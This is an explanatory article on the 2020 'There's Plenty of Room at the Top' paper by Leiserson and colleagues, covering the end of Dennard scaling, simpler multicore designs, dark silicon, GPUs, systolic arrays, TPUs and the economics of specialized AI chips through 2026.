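# Charles Leiserson on simpler processors and specialized chips after Moore's law

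## The 2020 paper and the end of Dennard scaling

For more than fifty years, computers got faster mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Smaller transistors let designers fit more of them into the same area and, for a long time, run them faster. In June 2020, seven computer scientists, including Leiserson and Thompson, argued in the journal *Science* that this source of speed was near its end and that others would have to replace it. Their paper, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, splits computing into two parts. The Bottom is semiconductor physics and chip fabrication, where the old gains came from. The Top is software, algorithms and hardware architecture. The title reverses the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 remark that there was plenty of room at the bottom.

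Charles Leiserson, the first-named author, has taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1981. He works on parallel computing, the splitting of a computation among many processors, and on its theory, "especially as it relates to engineering reality", according to CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's computer science laboratory. His co-authors were Neil Thompson (the corresponding author), Joel Emer, Bradley Kuszmaul, Butler Lampson, Daniel Sanchez and Tao Schardl. Emer also worked at Nvidia, which he joined in 2014, according to his biography for the SC17 conference. Nvidia makes graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many simple arithmetic lanes and are a standard example of the kind of hardware the paper recommends.

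The authors argue that the Top can still provide large gains, but less conveniently than shrinking transistors did. While transistors kept shrinking, someone with a slow program could wait two years and buy a faster machine. Gains at the Top, the authors wrote, will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Somebody has to find and remove the waste in a particular program or chip, and the benefit is mostly limited to that program or chip. MIT CSAIL's press release, *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, warned that an organization may not learn what the effort was worth until it has spent a lot of engineering time. In an interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, Leiserson compared the change to retirement, when the big raises stop and you try to get more out of what you have.

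Leiserson and his coauthors wanted to cut the software bloat that programmers had tolerated while processors kept getting faster. Leiserson demonstrated the possible gains with a program that multiplies two matrices of about 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. A simple version in Python took six hours, and a carefully tuned version took less than half a second. For algorithms, the group recommended work on new problem areas, on how methods scale, and on fitting them to modern hardware.

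For hardware, they propose what they call hardware streamlining, which means doing a given function with fewer transistors and less chip area so that the rest can do other work. A designer can use a simpler core (the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions), or tailor the hardware to one class of applications and leave out whatever that class does not need. Schardl said that tailored hardware could run applications tens to hundreds of times faster. For decades, each new chip had more transistors than the last, and the case for now using fewer of them for a job depends on two trends that people often confuse.

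### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow exponentially, and in 1975 he put the doubling time at two years. Moore's law covers only the number of transistors, while Dennard scaling covers their speed and power use. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion, the transistor switches faster and the power used per unit of chip area stays the same. In his 2018 lecture *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson called the two trends together "a printing press for the currency of performance".

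When Dennard scaling ended around 2004, clock rates stopped climbing at 2 to 4 gigahertz, but transistor counts kept growing. Moore's law slowed about a decade later. Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, tells students in the current version of Leiserson's course that Intel took from 2014 to 2019 to move from its 14-nanometre manufacturing generation to 10 nanometres, a step that had historically taken two years. The computer architect John Hennessy also reported in a January 2026 talk that the gap between generations was lengthening across the industry (Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*).

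Dennard's rule follows from a short calculation. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is capacitance (roughly, how much charge it takes to change the voltage at the transistor's output), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical factor by which each generation shrank a transistor's dimensions. Divide all lengths by 1.4 and each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Capacitance falls by 1.4, because the wires are shorter. If the voltage also falls by 1.4, V² halves. The smaller transistor switches 1.4 times faster, so the clock can speed up by that much. Multiply the three terms and the power per transistor comes to one half. With twice as many transistors in the same area, power per area has not moved.

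If the voltage stays fixed, V² no longer halves, and the fall in capacitance only offsets the faster clock. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and because twice as many fit in the same area, power per area doubles. Even at the old clock rate, power per area rises by a factor of 1.4.

| After one shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, old clock |
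|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance (C) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared (V²) | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If a shrink halves the area of each transistor but the voltage and power budget stay fixed, a designer can run the same number of transistors as before 1.4 times faster and leave half the chip unpowered. Under Dennard's rule, the same shrink gave twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times faster, for nearly a threefold gain.

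Real chips fell somewhere between the two cases. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, found that supply voltage had dropped by about 15 percent per generation, rather than the 30 percent required for Dennard scaling. With that smaller drop and the faster clock, power per area rises by a factor of about 1.4 every two years. Designers increased power further by raising clock speeds more than the smaller transistors alone allowed. They divided the work into shorter steps, so the clock could run several times faster on the same transistors. By the National Research Council's count, a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. By then, microprocessors used close to 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove.

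### Why the voltage stopped falling

The obstacle was leakage current. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even below the threshold, when the transistor should be off. The threshold acts as an energy barrier, and at any temperature above absolute zero a few electrons have enough energy to cross it. Their number grows exponentially as the barrier is lowered, so leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold.

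Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, so engineers could lower them generation after generation. But going from 800 to 400 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about 10,000, and by the 90-nanometre generation leakage had begun to affect the whole chip's power consumption. So the threshold stopped falling. The supply voltage had to stop too, because a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two, and lowering only the supply would slow the chip down.

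Leiserson told his students that leakage had become a much bigger concern than the power used in switching, but the National Research Council calculated that the most economical design for a given speed has leakage at roughly 30 percent of switching power. Either way, the voltage can no longer be lowered. Chilling the chip would reduce the leakage, but refrigeration usually uses more power than it saves. Exotic materials don't help much either, because any device that controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier has the same problem.

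### Serial speed after 2004

Chipmakers still had more transistors every two years but could no longer use them to raise clock speeds, so they put several cores on each chip. Extra cores didn't automatically speed up software the way faster clocks had, because a program written as one sequence of steps runs on one core and leaves the others idle.

The paper's benchmark figure shows this change in microprocessors from 1985 to 2015. It plots their clock frequency and two scores from the test programs of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), all relative to Intel's 80386 DX of 1985. The largely serial score, SPECint, reflects how long a machine takes to finish single tasks, and the parallel score, SPECint-rate, reflects how much work it completes per unit of time. Until about 2004, a typical chip had one core, so the two scores rose together, driven by higher clock frequencies.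 After that, clock frequency stayed flat and the parallel score pulled ahead of the serial one.

Independent data show the same shift from faster clocks to more cores. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) averaged the clock speeds and core counts of machines for which manufacturers had submitted results to each edition of the SPEC tests, in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*. Between the 2000 and 2017 editions, the average clock speed rose from 2,220 to 2,571 megahertz, with nearly all of that rise before the 2006 edition, and the average number of cores rose from 2.4 to 16.5. Most of the machines are for business use, so a laptop would have fewer cores.

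Serial speed has grown more slowly since the break. The best-known figures come from a textbook chart by Hennessy and David Patterson, reproduced in Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*. The chart shows growth of 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 percent until 2011, under 12 percent until 2015, and 3.5 percent after that, a rate at which performance doubles every twenty years.

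That final number now looks too pessimistic. Hennessy and Patterson published it in 2019, when there were too few results from the 2017 edition of the tests to plot. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s*, a blog analysis from March 2026, had those results and found growth of 10.5 percent a year over the life of that edition. It also found growth of 26 percent a year in the 1990s, half the textbook figure, probably because it tracks average machines, rather than the leading ones the textbook tracks. Its figures are therefore best compared with each other, and they show annual growth slowing from 26 percent in the 1990s to 14 percent in the 2000s and 10.5 percent since 2017. An earlier post, The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), fitted a straight line to 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and found that they were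 still rising, while clock rates were not. A straight line adds the same amount each year, so the percentage gain keeps shrinking.

Some of this growth comes from parallelism, because compilers can split a nominally serial test program across several cores without the programmer's help. Hennessy and Patterson warned that this had raised the fastest scores since 2007. One early attempt to remove the effect, *a look back at single threaded cpu performance* (2012), still found growth of 21 percent a year after 2004, so parallelism did not account for most of the progress in those years. No comparable correction exists for the recent 10.5 percent, which is best taken as an upper estimate. The serial growth has sources other than clock speed, chiefly faster memory and larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip that hold the data a program is likely to need next). Serial speed has therefore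 kept growing since 2004, though much more slowly than before.

Bigger caches are one example of how computer architects have long used transistors to make serial code run faster. Until the end of the 1990s a commercial microprocessor typically had a single core, as *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) recounts, and architects used each new supply of transistors to add circuits to that core. These circuits start several instructions at once, run instructions out of order when the next one has to wait for data, and predict which way a program will branch. González says these techniques reached diminishing returns in the early 2000s. Architects could still keep adding such circuits while the supply of transistors doubled every two years. Leiserson and colleagues conclude that once the doubling ends, architects should instead remove circuitry that does little for the work at hand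 and use the space for more units that work in parallel.

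## Simpler cores and more parallelism

The simplest kind of core runs a program's instructions one at a time, in order. If an instruction needs data that hasn't arrived from main memory, the core waits, often for several hundred clock cycles. Most of the extra transistors in a complex core are there to avoid this waiting.

With out-of-order execution, the core keeps a window of upcoming instructions and starts any whose inputs are ready, even if an earlier one is still waiting. Programs branch every few instructions, and the core often reaches a branch before its outcome has been computed. The core then predicts the outcome from the branch's past behavior (branch prediction) and starts on the instructions along the predicted path (speculative execution). If the prediction was wrong, it throws that work away. Large caches shorten the waits for data from memory.

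Each of these techniques gains less the further a designer pushes it. Whenever an instruction finishes, the core has to check which waiting instructions need its result, so the circuitry grows faster than the window does. Instructions at the far end of the window are also less likely to be useful, because a core that guesses each branch correctly 95 percent of the time has only about a 60 percent chance of still being on the right path after ten branches. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *The MANYCORE Revolution* reports that computer scientists in Berkeley thought the industry had arguably over-engineered its cores for a few percentage points of performance.

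A core can get some of the same benefit with much less circuitry. The Load Slice Core, a research design from 2015, replaces the full window with two queues. Instructions that lead to memory fetches go into the second queue, where they can run ahead of the others, and the core chooses only between the instructions at the front of each queue. Cores of this kind overlap many of their memory waits with a fraction of the energy that full out-of-order execution uses, according to *Freeway to Memory Level Parallelism in Slice-Out-of-Order Cores* (2022).

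### Trading one large core for several small ones

In the simplest case Leiserson and colleagues describe, a designer halves the number of transistors in a core so that two cores fit where there was one. This helps only if the work has enough parallelism to keep both cores busy and the two together do more than the one they replaced.

For the second condition, there is a rule of thumb, called Pollack's rule, that a core's speed grows as the square root of its area. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research labs, noticed that each new Intel design since the i386 had taken two to three times the area of the one before, on comparable manufacturing, and had run 1.4 to 1.7 times faster. Design & Reuse's *Multicore gives more bang for the buck* reports these speedups, which are almost exactly the square roots of two and three.

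The following illustration uses Pollack's rule and is not in the 2020 paper. If n cores, each with 1/n of the area, replace a single core, each runs at 1/√n of the original speed. Together they are √n times as fast as the original, provided they all have work. Knox College's course slides *Pollack's rule for system modeling* (2026) use the example of four quarter-size cores. Each is half as fast as the original, so the four together are at best twice as fast.

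Now suppose that some of the program is serial and can use only one core. Call its share of the original running time s, and set that running time to 1. The serial part now takes √n times longer and the parallel part takes √n times less, so the new running time is

s√n + (1 − s)/√n

The change pays if this is less than 1, which works out to

s < 1/(√n + 1)

With two simpler cores, the program runs faster than on one complex core if less than 41 percent of it is serial. With 16 simpler cores, the limit is 20 percent.

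| Small cores | Speed of each | Speed-up, fully parallel | Speed-up, 10% serial | Speed-up, 30% serial | Break-even serial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 11% |

A program whose serial fraction is s runs fastest on (1 − s)/s cores, the number at which its serial and parallel parts take equally long. A program that is 10 percent serial runs fastest on nine cores, where it is only 1.67 times faster than on the original core.

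The better-known version of this problem is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It covers the case where a designer adds more cores without slowing any of them down. The speed-up is then

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, a program that is 10 percent serial can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it gets. Hennessy (2020) plotted the speed-up under this law for up to about 64 cores. By the formula, 64 cores give a speed-up of 39 if 1 percent of the work is serial, and less than 11 if 8 percent is. Adding cores does not slow a program down under this law, but simplifying the cores can, because the serial part then runs more slowly.

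An obvious compromise is to combine a few large cores for serial work with small ones. Mytton observes in his comments on the 2020 paper, in *Paper notes*, that Apple's M1 laptop chip has four fast cores and four efficient ones.

### Dark silicon

Power limits a chip as well as area. Shrinking transistors stopped bringing the voltage down, so a designer who fits twice as many cores on a chip may be unable to run them all. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defined "dark silicon" as the fraction of a chip that must be powered off at all times because of power constraints.

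Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, tried to work out how large that fraction would become. They collected speed and power figures for 152 real processors. For the 45-nanometre generation, they fitted one curve for the least power and another for the least area that a core needs to reach a given speed on serial tests. They then projected the curves through five more generations, down to 8 nanometres. The cores on each imaginary chip had to share 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the power and area of four cores in an Intel chip of the time. Within those limits, they searched for the fastest design on 12 parallel test programs, trying a hundred core sizes and several mixtures of large and small cores.

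Even the best designs left 21 percent of the core area dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speed-up over the five generations was 7.9-fold, compared with 32-fold if performance had doubled each generation. With more cautious assumptions about future transistors, the average speed-up was 3.5-fold.

Power is only part of the reason some of the chip area stayed dark. The researchers stopped adding cores once a doubling brought less than 10 percent more speed, and some of the test programs were only about 75 percent parallel, so there was too little parallel work to use the whole chip. The 7.9 figure also rests on an industry roadmap that now looks far too optimistic. The roadmap implied that a 3-gigahertz Intel Core 2 Duo would run at nearly 12 gigahertz if built at 8 nanometres. Real clock rates have stayed far below that, so the cautious projection seems the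 better guide.

Hennessy's estimate for a 64-core chip at 7 nanometres was milder. With a limit of 180 watts, 46 of the 64 cores could run at once, and with 220 watts, 56 could.

One reply to the dark silicon argument is that simpler cores use less energy per operation, so more of them can run on the same power. The two fitted curves let us check this. The table compares a fast 45-nanometre core, which scores 40 on the serial tests, with smaller cores that fill the same area.

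| Cores in the same area | Score of each | Combined score | Combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 30 W |
| 2 | 23 | 47 | 24 W |
| 4 | 6 | 25 | 10 W |

Splitting the core once raises total performance by 17 percent, less than half the gain Pollack's rule predicts. Splitting it again lowers total performance, because even a slow core needs at least about 7 square millimetres of circuitry on this curve. But performance per watt keeps improving, and the four small cores do nearly twice as much work per watt as the single large one. Efficiency matters more with every generation, since shrinking transistors frees up area faster than it saves power. The reply is therefore valid, but it doesn't eliminate the fourfold shortfall, because Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues had already let their search select small cores wherever those performed best.

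Designers can also keep every core on and run them all more slowly. Slower clocks cut power directly and often allow a slightly lower voltage. Within months of the Esmaeilzadeh study, Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that dark silicon was not inevitable.

### The GPU as the furthest case

Leiserson and colleagues discuss the GPU under domain specialization because manufacturers first built it for graphics. The GPU also takes core simplification about as far as it will go. *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 2* (2020), from a course at Louisiana State University, describes the approach as finding the core design with the most arithmetic operations per unit of area or power, then filling the chip with copies of it.

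A GPU has little of the machinery for guessing and reordering. Its arithmetic units, called lanes, work in groups. One control circuit fetches and decodes each instruction, such as a multiplication, for a whole group, and every lane carries it out on its own numbers. This spreads the overhead of handling the instruction across the group. If the program groups 32 items together and the hardware has 16 lanes, the instruction takes two clock cycles. Each lane is slower than a CPU core, but the GPU makes up for this by having many lanes.

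GPUs also handle slow memory differently. While waiting for data, a complex core tries to run other instructions from the same stream, whereas a GPU switches to another group of threads whose data has already arrived. Switching takes almost no time because the GPU keeps the working values of many groups on the chip at once.

This arrangement needs a lot of similar work. If the items in a group take different paths at a branch, the hardware runs the paths in turn, leaving some lanes idle each time. If there are too few groups, the GPU has nothing to switch to while it waits. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated that eight GPU-style cores fit in the area of one Intel Atom, a small low-power CPU core. Yet in their projection to 8 nanometres, GPU-like chips gained only a factor of 2.7 on the same 12 programs, compared with 7.9 for CPU-like chips.

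Multiplying matrices suits a GPU much better, since a program can compute millions of entries in the result independently. Leiserson and colleagues also ran their matrix test on a GPU and found it about 360,000 times faster than the original Python program, though most of that speedup came from software. Intel (2020) reproduced the paper's figures for the CPU versions in a conference talk, and the table adds the GPU result.

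| Version | Speed relative to Python | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | |
| Java | 11 | 11 |
| C | 47 | 4 |
| C, with loops split among the cores | 366 | 8 |
| Matrices repeatedly divided into smaller blocks | 6,727 | 18 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 23,224 | 3.5 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 62,806 | 2.7 |
| GPU | about 360,000 | 5.7 |

The GPU contributed only the last factor, a little under six. Even the CPU's gain of 62,806 needed parallel hardware, because several of the steps used cores and vector units that had been idle (a vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at once, like a small set of GPU lanes). The gain from each step also depends on the order of the steps. *GEMM the new Gem*, by Ma, Hanindhito and colleagues, gives results from a version of the test used in an MIT course, in which the programmers rearranged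 the loops before splitting them among the cores. There, the splitting gave a factor of 18 rather than 8, probably because the cores spent less time waiting for memory.

Ma and colleagues found a GPU advantage in the same range in their own measurements from early 2025. A well-tuned library took 50 milliseconds for the multiplication on a 64-core AMD server processor and 7.2 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU, making the GPU about seven times as fast. Both runs used the same precision, and the GPU run did not use tensor cores (circuits built only for matrix arithmetic). A textbook-style GPU program took 26 milliseconds on the same A100, only about twice as fast as the tuned library on the CPU. So anyone who compares a tuned GPU program with an untuned CPU program will attribute to the chip much of the speedup that came from programmers' tuning.

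### Server processors in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose processors have followed the paper's advice about halfway. Their core counts have risen. AMD's EPYC 9965, released in late 2024, has 192 compact cores, and the related EPYC 9755 has 128 full-size ones. Both are rated at 500 watts. At their base clocks of 2.25 and 2.7 gigahertz, the 192 compact cores together run 25 percent more clock cycles per second than the 128 full-size cores.

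But AMD's compact core has the same logical design as the full-size core and runs the same instructions, so it is hardly simpler. AMD made it smaller mainly by packing the circuits more tightly, which limits the clock rate, and gave each core half as much of the chip's largest cache. Intel went further and developed a separate family of small cores. Its Clearwater Forest server processors, from 2026, have up to 288 of them.

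Chips like these suit cloud companies, whose servers handle thousands of unrelated requests at once. The work is already divided into requests, so it doesn't matter much if the program handling each one is serial. Each request does take longer on a slower core, which is one reason AMD and Intel still sell chips with faster cores.

These core counts don't refute Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, whose best CPU-like designs typically had fewer than 64 cores, because those cores had to share 125 watts and a piece of silicon about a centimetre across. Manufacturers got past the projected limit largely by using more power and silicon. Today's largest server processors use several times as much power, and their cores are spread over many pieces of silicon. Customers pay for the electricity and cooling.

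Meanwhile, the flagship cores kept growing. The out-of-order window in Intel's large cores held 224 instructions in 2015 (Skylake), 512 in 2021 (Golden Cove) and 576 in 2024 (Lion Cove). AMD's grew from 320 in Zen 4 to 448 in Zen 5. Even the small cores have become complicated. Those in Intel's Clearwater Forest have a window of 416 instructions, up from 256 in the company's previous small-core server chip and nearly twice what its large core had in 2015.

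This is partly because manufacturers have continued to get more transistors, so they have been able to both add cores and enlarge them. The other reason is that programs have serial parts, which run more slowly on small cores. By the worked example above, a desktop program that is 30 percent serial would run about a quarter slower on 16 small cores than on the large one they replaced. Intel's desktop chips therefore combine the two kinds. The Core Ultra 9 285K of 2024, for example, has eight large cores and 16 small ones.

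## Chips specialized for neural networks, and when they pay

Domain specialization, the tailoring of hardware to one class of applications, goes a step beyond simpler cores. Neural networks suit it unusually well because nearly all their arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. Developers find good weights by training the network on examples. Running the trained network is called inference.

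### Where the gains come from

A general-purpose core spends most of its energy handling instructions and very little on arithmetic. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) report in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that, in the 28-nanometre generation, adding two 32-bit integers takes 63 femtojoules, but running one add instruction on an out-of-order ARM core takes more than 250,000, about 4,000 times as much. The core uses the rest to fetch, decode and schedule the instruction, predict branches and move data. Simplifying the core removes much of this overhead, but even a simple in-order core spends over 90 percent of its energy on it.

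Dally and his co-authors also describe Darwin, an accelerator that compares DNA sequences. One step of the comparison took an Intel Xeon processor 37 clock cycles and 81 nanojoules. Darwin does the step in one cycle with 3.1 picojoules, 26,000 times less energy, although its circuits are three manufacturing generations older. It also works on 4,096 steps at once. Only a tenth of that energy goes into arithmetic, and the rest goes into writing four bits to a small memory. Once a designer has removed the instruction overhead, memory uses most of the energy.

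Lower precision also saves energy and area. Inference often works well enough with 8-bit integers, and multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). For addition, the savings are 13-fold in energy and 38-fold in area.

The third saving comes from fetching data once and using it many times. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² input numbers, so each number is used in n multiplications. A chip that fetched both inputs from memory for every multiplication would waste most of its energy on fetching.

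### Systolic arrays

A systolic array avoids this waste by passing each number from one arithmetic unit to the next. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the idea in a report they first wrote in 1978 (Kung and Leiserson (1979), in *Systolic Arrays for (VLSI)*). The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart, because data moves through the array in regular pulses. At each pulse, a unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes its data to its neighbors. Kung and Leiserson wanted cheap special-purpose devices that could plug into an ordinary computer, and they expected the short, regular wiring to keep manufacturing costs down. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College credit an earlier machine, the wartime codebreaker Colossus, with the first systolic arrays, in 1944.

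In Kung and Leiserson's design for multiplying matrices, all three matrices move through a hexagonal grid. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has a design that is easier to follow, a square grid in which the weights stay in place. Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each unit in a two-by-two grid holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move right, while the running totals move down. The first column of the inputs (1, then 3) feeds the top row of units. The second column (2, then 4) feeds the bottom row and starts one step later, so that each input meets the right total.

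| Step | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (weight 6) | Bottom left (weight 7) | Bottom right (weight 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The numbers in bold leave the bottom of the array as the finished product, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice. No unit fetches an instruction for its multiplication, and no partial total goes back to memory. Half the slots in the table are empty because the array has to fill and drain, but that share shrinks as more rows of input are fed through.

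A systolic array 256 units wide reads each input once and uses it in 256 multiplications. Norman Jouppi, who led the TPU's design, says the array cuts the energy overhead of each computation more than tenfold (Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*). He also says that mainstream computer architects had largely forgotten systolic arrays before Google adopted them.

### The first TPU

Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centers needed. The chip went into service in 2015 and did only inference. Its matrix unit is a systolic array of 256 by 256 units, each of which can do a multiplication and an addition in every clock cycle. At 700 megahertz, the peak is

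256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

The chip has no branch prediction, out-of-order execution or caches, and its control circuits take up just 2 percent of the area.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel Haswell CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU on six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work. The TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the other two chips, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks*, a later article by Google engineers, explains the wide range for efficiency. The TPU did 34 times as much work per watt as the CPU when the power of the whole server was counted, and 83 times as much when the host machine's power was left out.

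These results are old, and the comparison favored the TPU in some ways. The K80 ran without its faster clock mode, and Google's need for quick responses kept the CPU and GPU from processing work in large batches. Those were real constraints in Google's data centers, but other users had different ones. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its newer P40 GPU, which could also do 8-bit arithmetic, was about twice as fast as the TPU. The P40 was rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75.

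A specialized chip can have more arithmetic units than its memory can supply with data. The TPU often ran far below its peak speed for this reason. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a program had to use each weight about 1,350 times per read from memory. The most heavily used type of network at Google, which made up 61 percent of the workload, used each weight at most 200 times per read, so it could reach only about 15 percent of the peak. Google's engineers calculated that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

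### Tensor cores

Nvidia instead put specialized circuits inside a chip that remained broadly programmable. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes the tensor cores in Nvidia's Volta GPUs. In a single cycle, each one multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add operations. The inputs have 16 bits, and the totals can have 32. A block of the GPU contains two tensor cores and 16 ordinary 32-bit units. Together, the two tensor cores do 128 multiply-and-adds per cycle, eight times as many as the 16 ordinary units, though at lower precision.

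A single matrix instruction triggers so much arithmetic that the overhead of fetching it hardly matters. Dally and colleagues found that this made GPUs nearly as efficient as fully specialized chips for deep learning. Nvidia's T4 GPU classified 70.6 images per second per watt and Habana's Goya accelerator classified 150, but Dally and colleagues attributed the gap to the type of memory and said the two chips' arithmetic was about equally efficient. Dally was Nvidia's chief scientist, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but the state of the market seemed to support it. In *Understanding the Limits of Conventional Hardware Architectures for Deep-Learning*, Davies, Labiosa and Sankaralingam (2021) counted almost 100 startups and more than $5 billion of venture capital in deep-learning hardware over five years, and still judged Nvidia's tensor-core systems the best for speed, ready-made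 software and range of networks.

Leiserson and colleagues use the term "broadening" for extending a specialized chip to further kinds of work. The GPU is the standard example. It moved from graphics to scientific computing and then to neural networks. The TPU has broadened too. For the second generation, which had to handle training as well as inference, Google's designers started from a conventional vector processor and added matrix operations.

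### Why slower progress favors special chips

Engineers knew how to build systolic arrays in the 1970s, yet for decades few companies sold special-purpose processors in large numbers. Leiserson and colleagues give an economic reason. While Moore's law held, general-purpose chips soon caught up with a special-purpose chip, so its maker had little time to recover the design cost. Designing a chip for a wider range of uses was usually the better choice, because it spread that cost over more buyers. When general-purpose chips improve slowly, a special-purpose chip keeps its lead for longer, so Leiserson and colleagues forecast more special-purpose devices.

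A short calculation makes the argument precise. Suppose a special chip is A times as good as today's general-purpose chip, and general-purpose chips improve by a fraction g each year. After t years they are (1 + g)^t times as good as today, so they catch up when

t = ln A / ln(1 + g)

The rates come from *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018). Neil Thompson also co-wrote the 2020 paper. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10 percent a year after 2008. The table uses 8 percent for the slower period.

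| Initial advantage (A) | Years until overtaken at 48% a year | Years until overtaken at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 60 |

A twofold advantage used to disappear in less time than it takes to design many chips. At the slower rate, it lasts nine years.

The formula leaves out the cost of designing the chip, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $80 million for leading-edge manufacturing in 2018. That adds more than $5,000 per chip if 15,000 are made, or $80 per chip if a million are made. They calculated how many specialized processors a buyer would need before the speed-up justified the extra cost.

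| Speed-up over a general-purpose chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

For a market of about 83,000 processors, then, the speed-up needed to break even fell from 100 times to 2 times.

Thompson and Spanuth compare this with the history of electric motors. Around 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, and the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could attach to various appliances. Universal motors did not get better and cheaper fast enough to suit every use, so manufacturers put a different motor in each appliance. They argue that processors stayed universal for so long because their performance per dollar improved much faster.

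### The forecast in 2026

Special-purpose devices are already in use, at least in AI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all run AI chips of their own design, and Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators in China. The table compares manufacturers' peak figures for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in chips from 2024 to 2026.

| Chip | Type | Peak, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | GPU with tensor cores | about 4,500 |
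| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | custom accelerator | about 4,600 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | custom accelerator | over 5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | custom accelerator | about 2,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | custom accelerator | about 1,000 |

Google's chip and Nvidia's have nearly the same peak performance, so the TPU no longer has the large lead it had in 2015, although peak figures don't measure how fast a chip runs real networks. Google has since specialized further by splitting its eighth generation, announced in April 2026, into two chips, one for training and one for inference.

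GPUs still provide most of the world's AI computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips accounted for a little over 60 percent of it, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. These shares understate how specialized AI hardware has become, because most of the AI arithmetic on a GPU runs on tensor cores. The tensor cores on Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its ordinary lanes can do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations.

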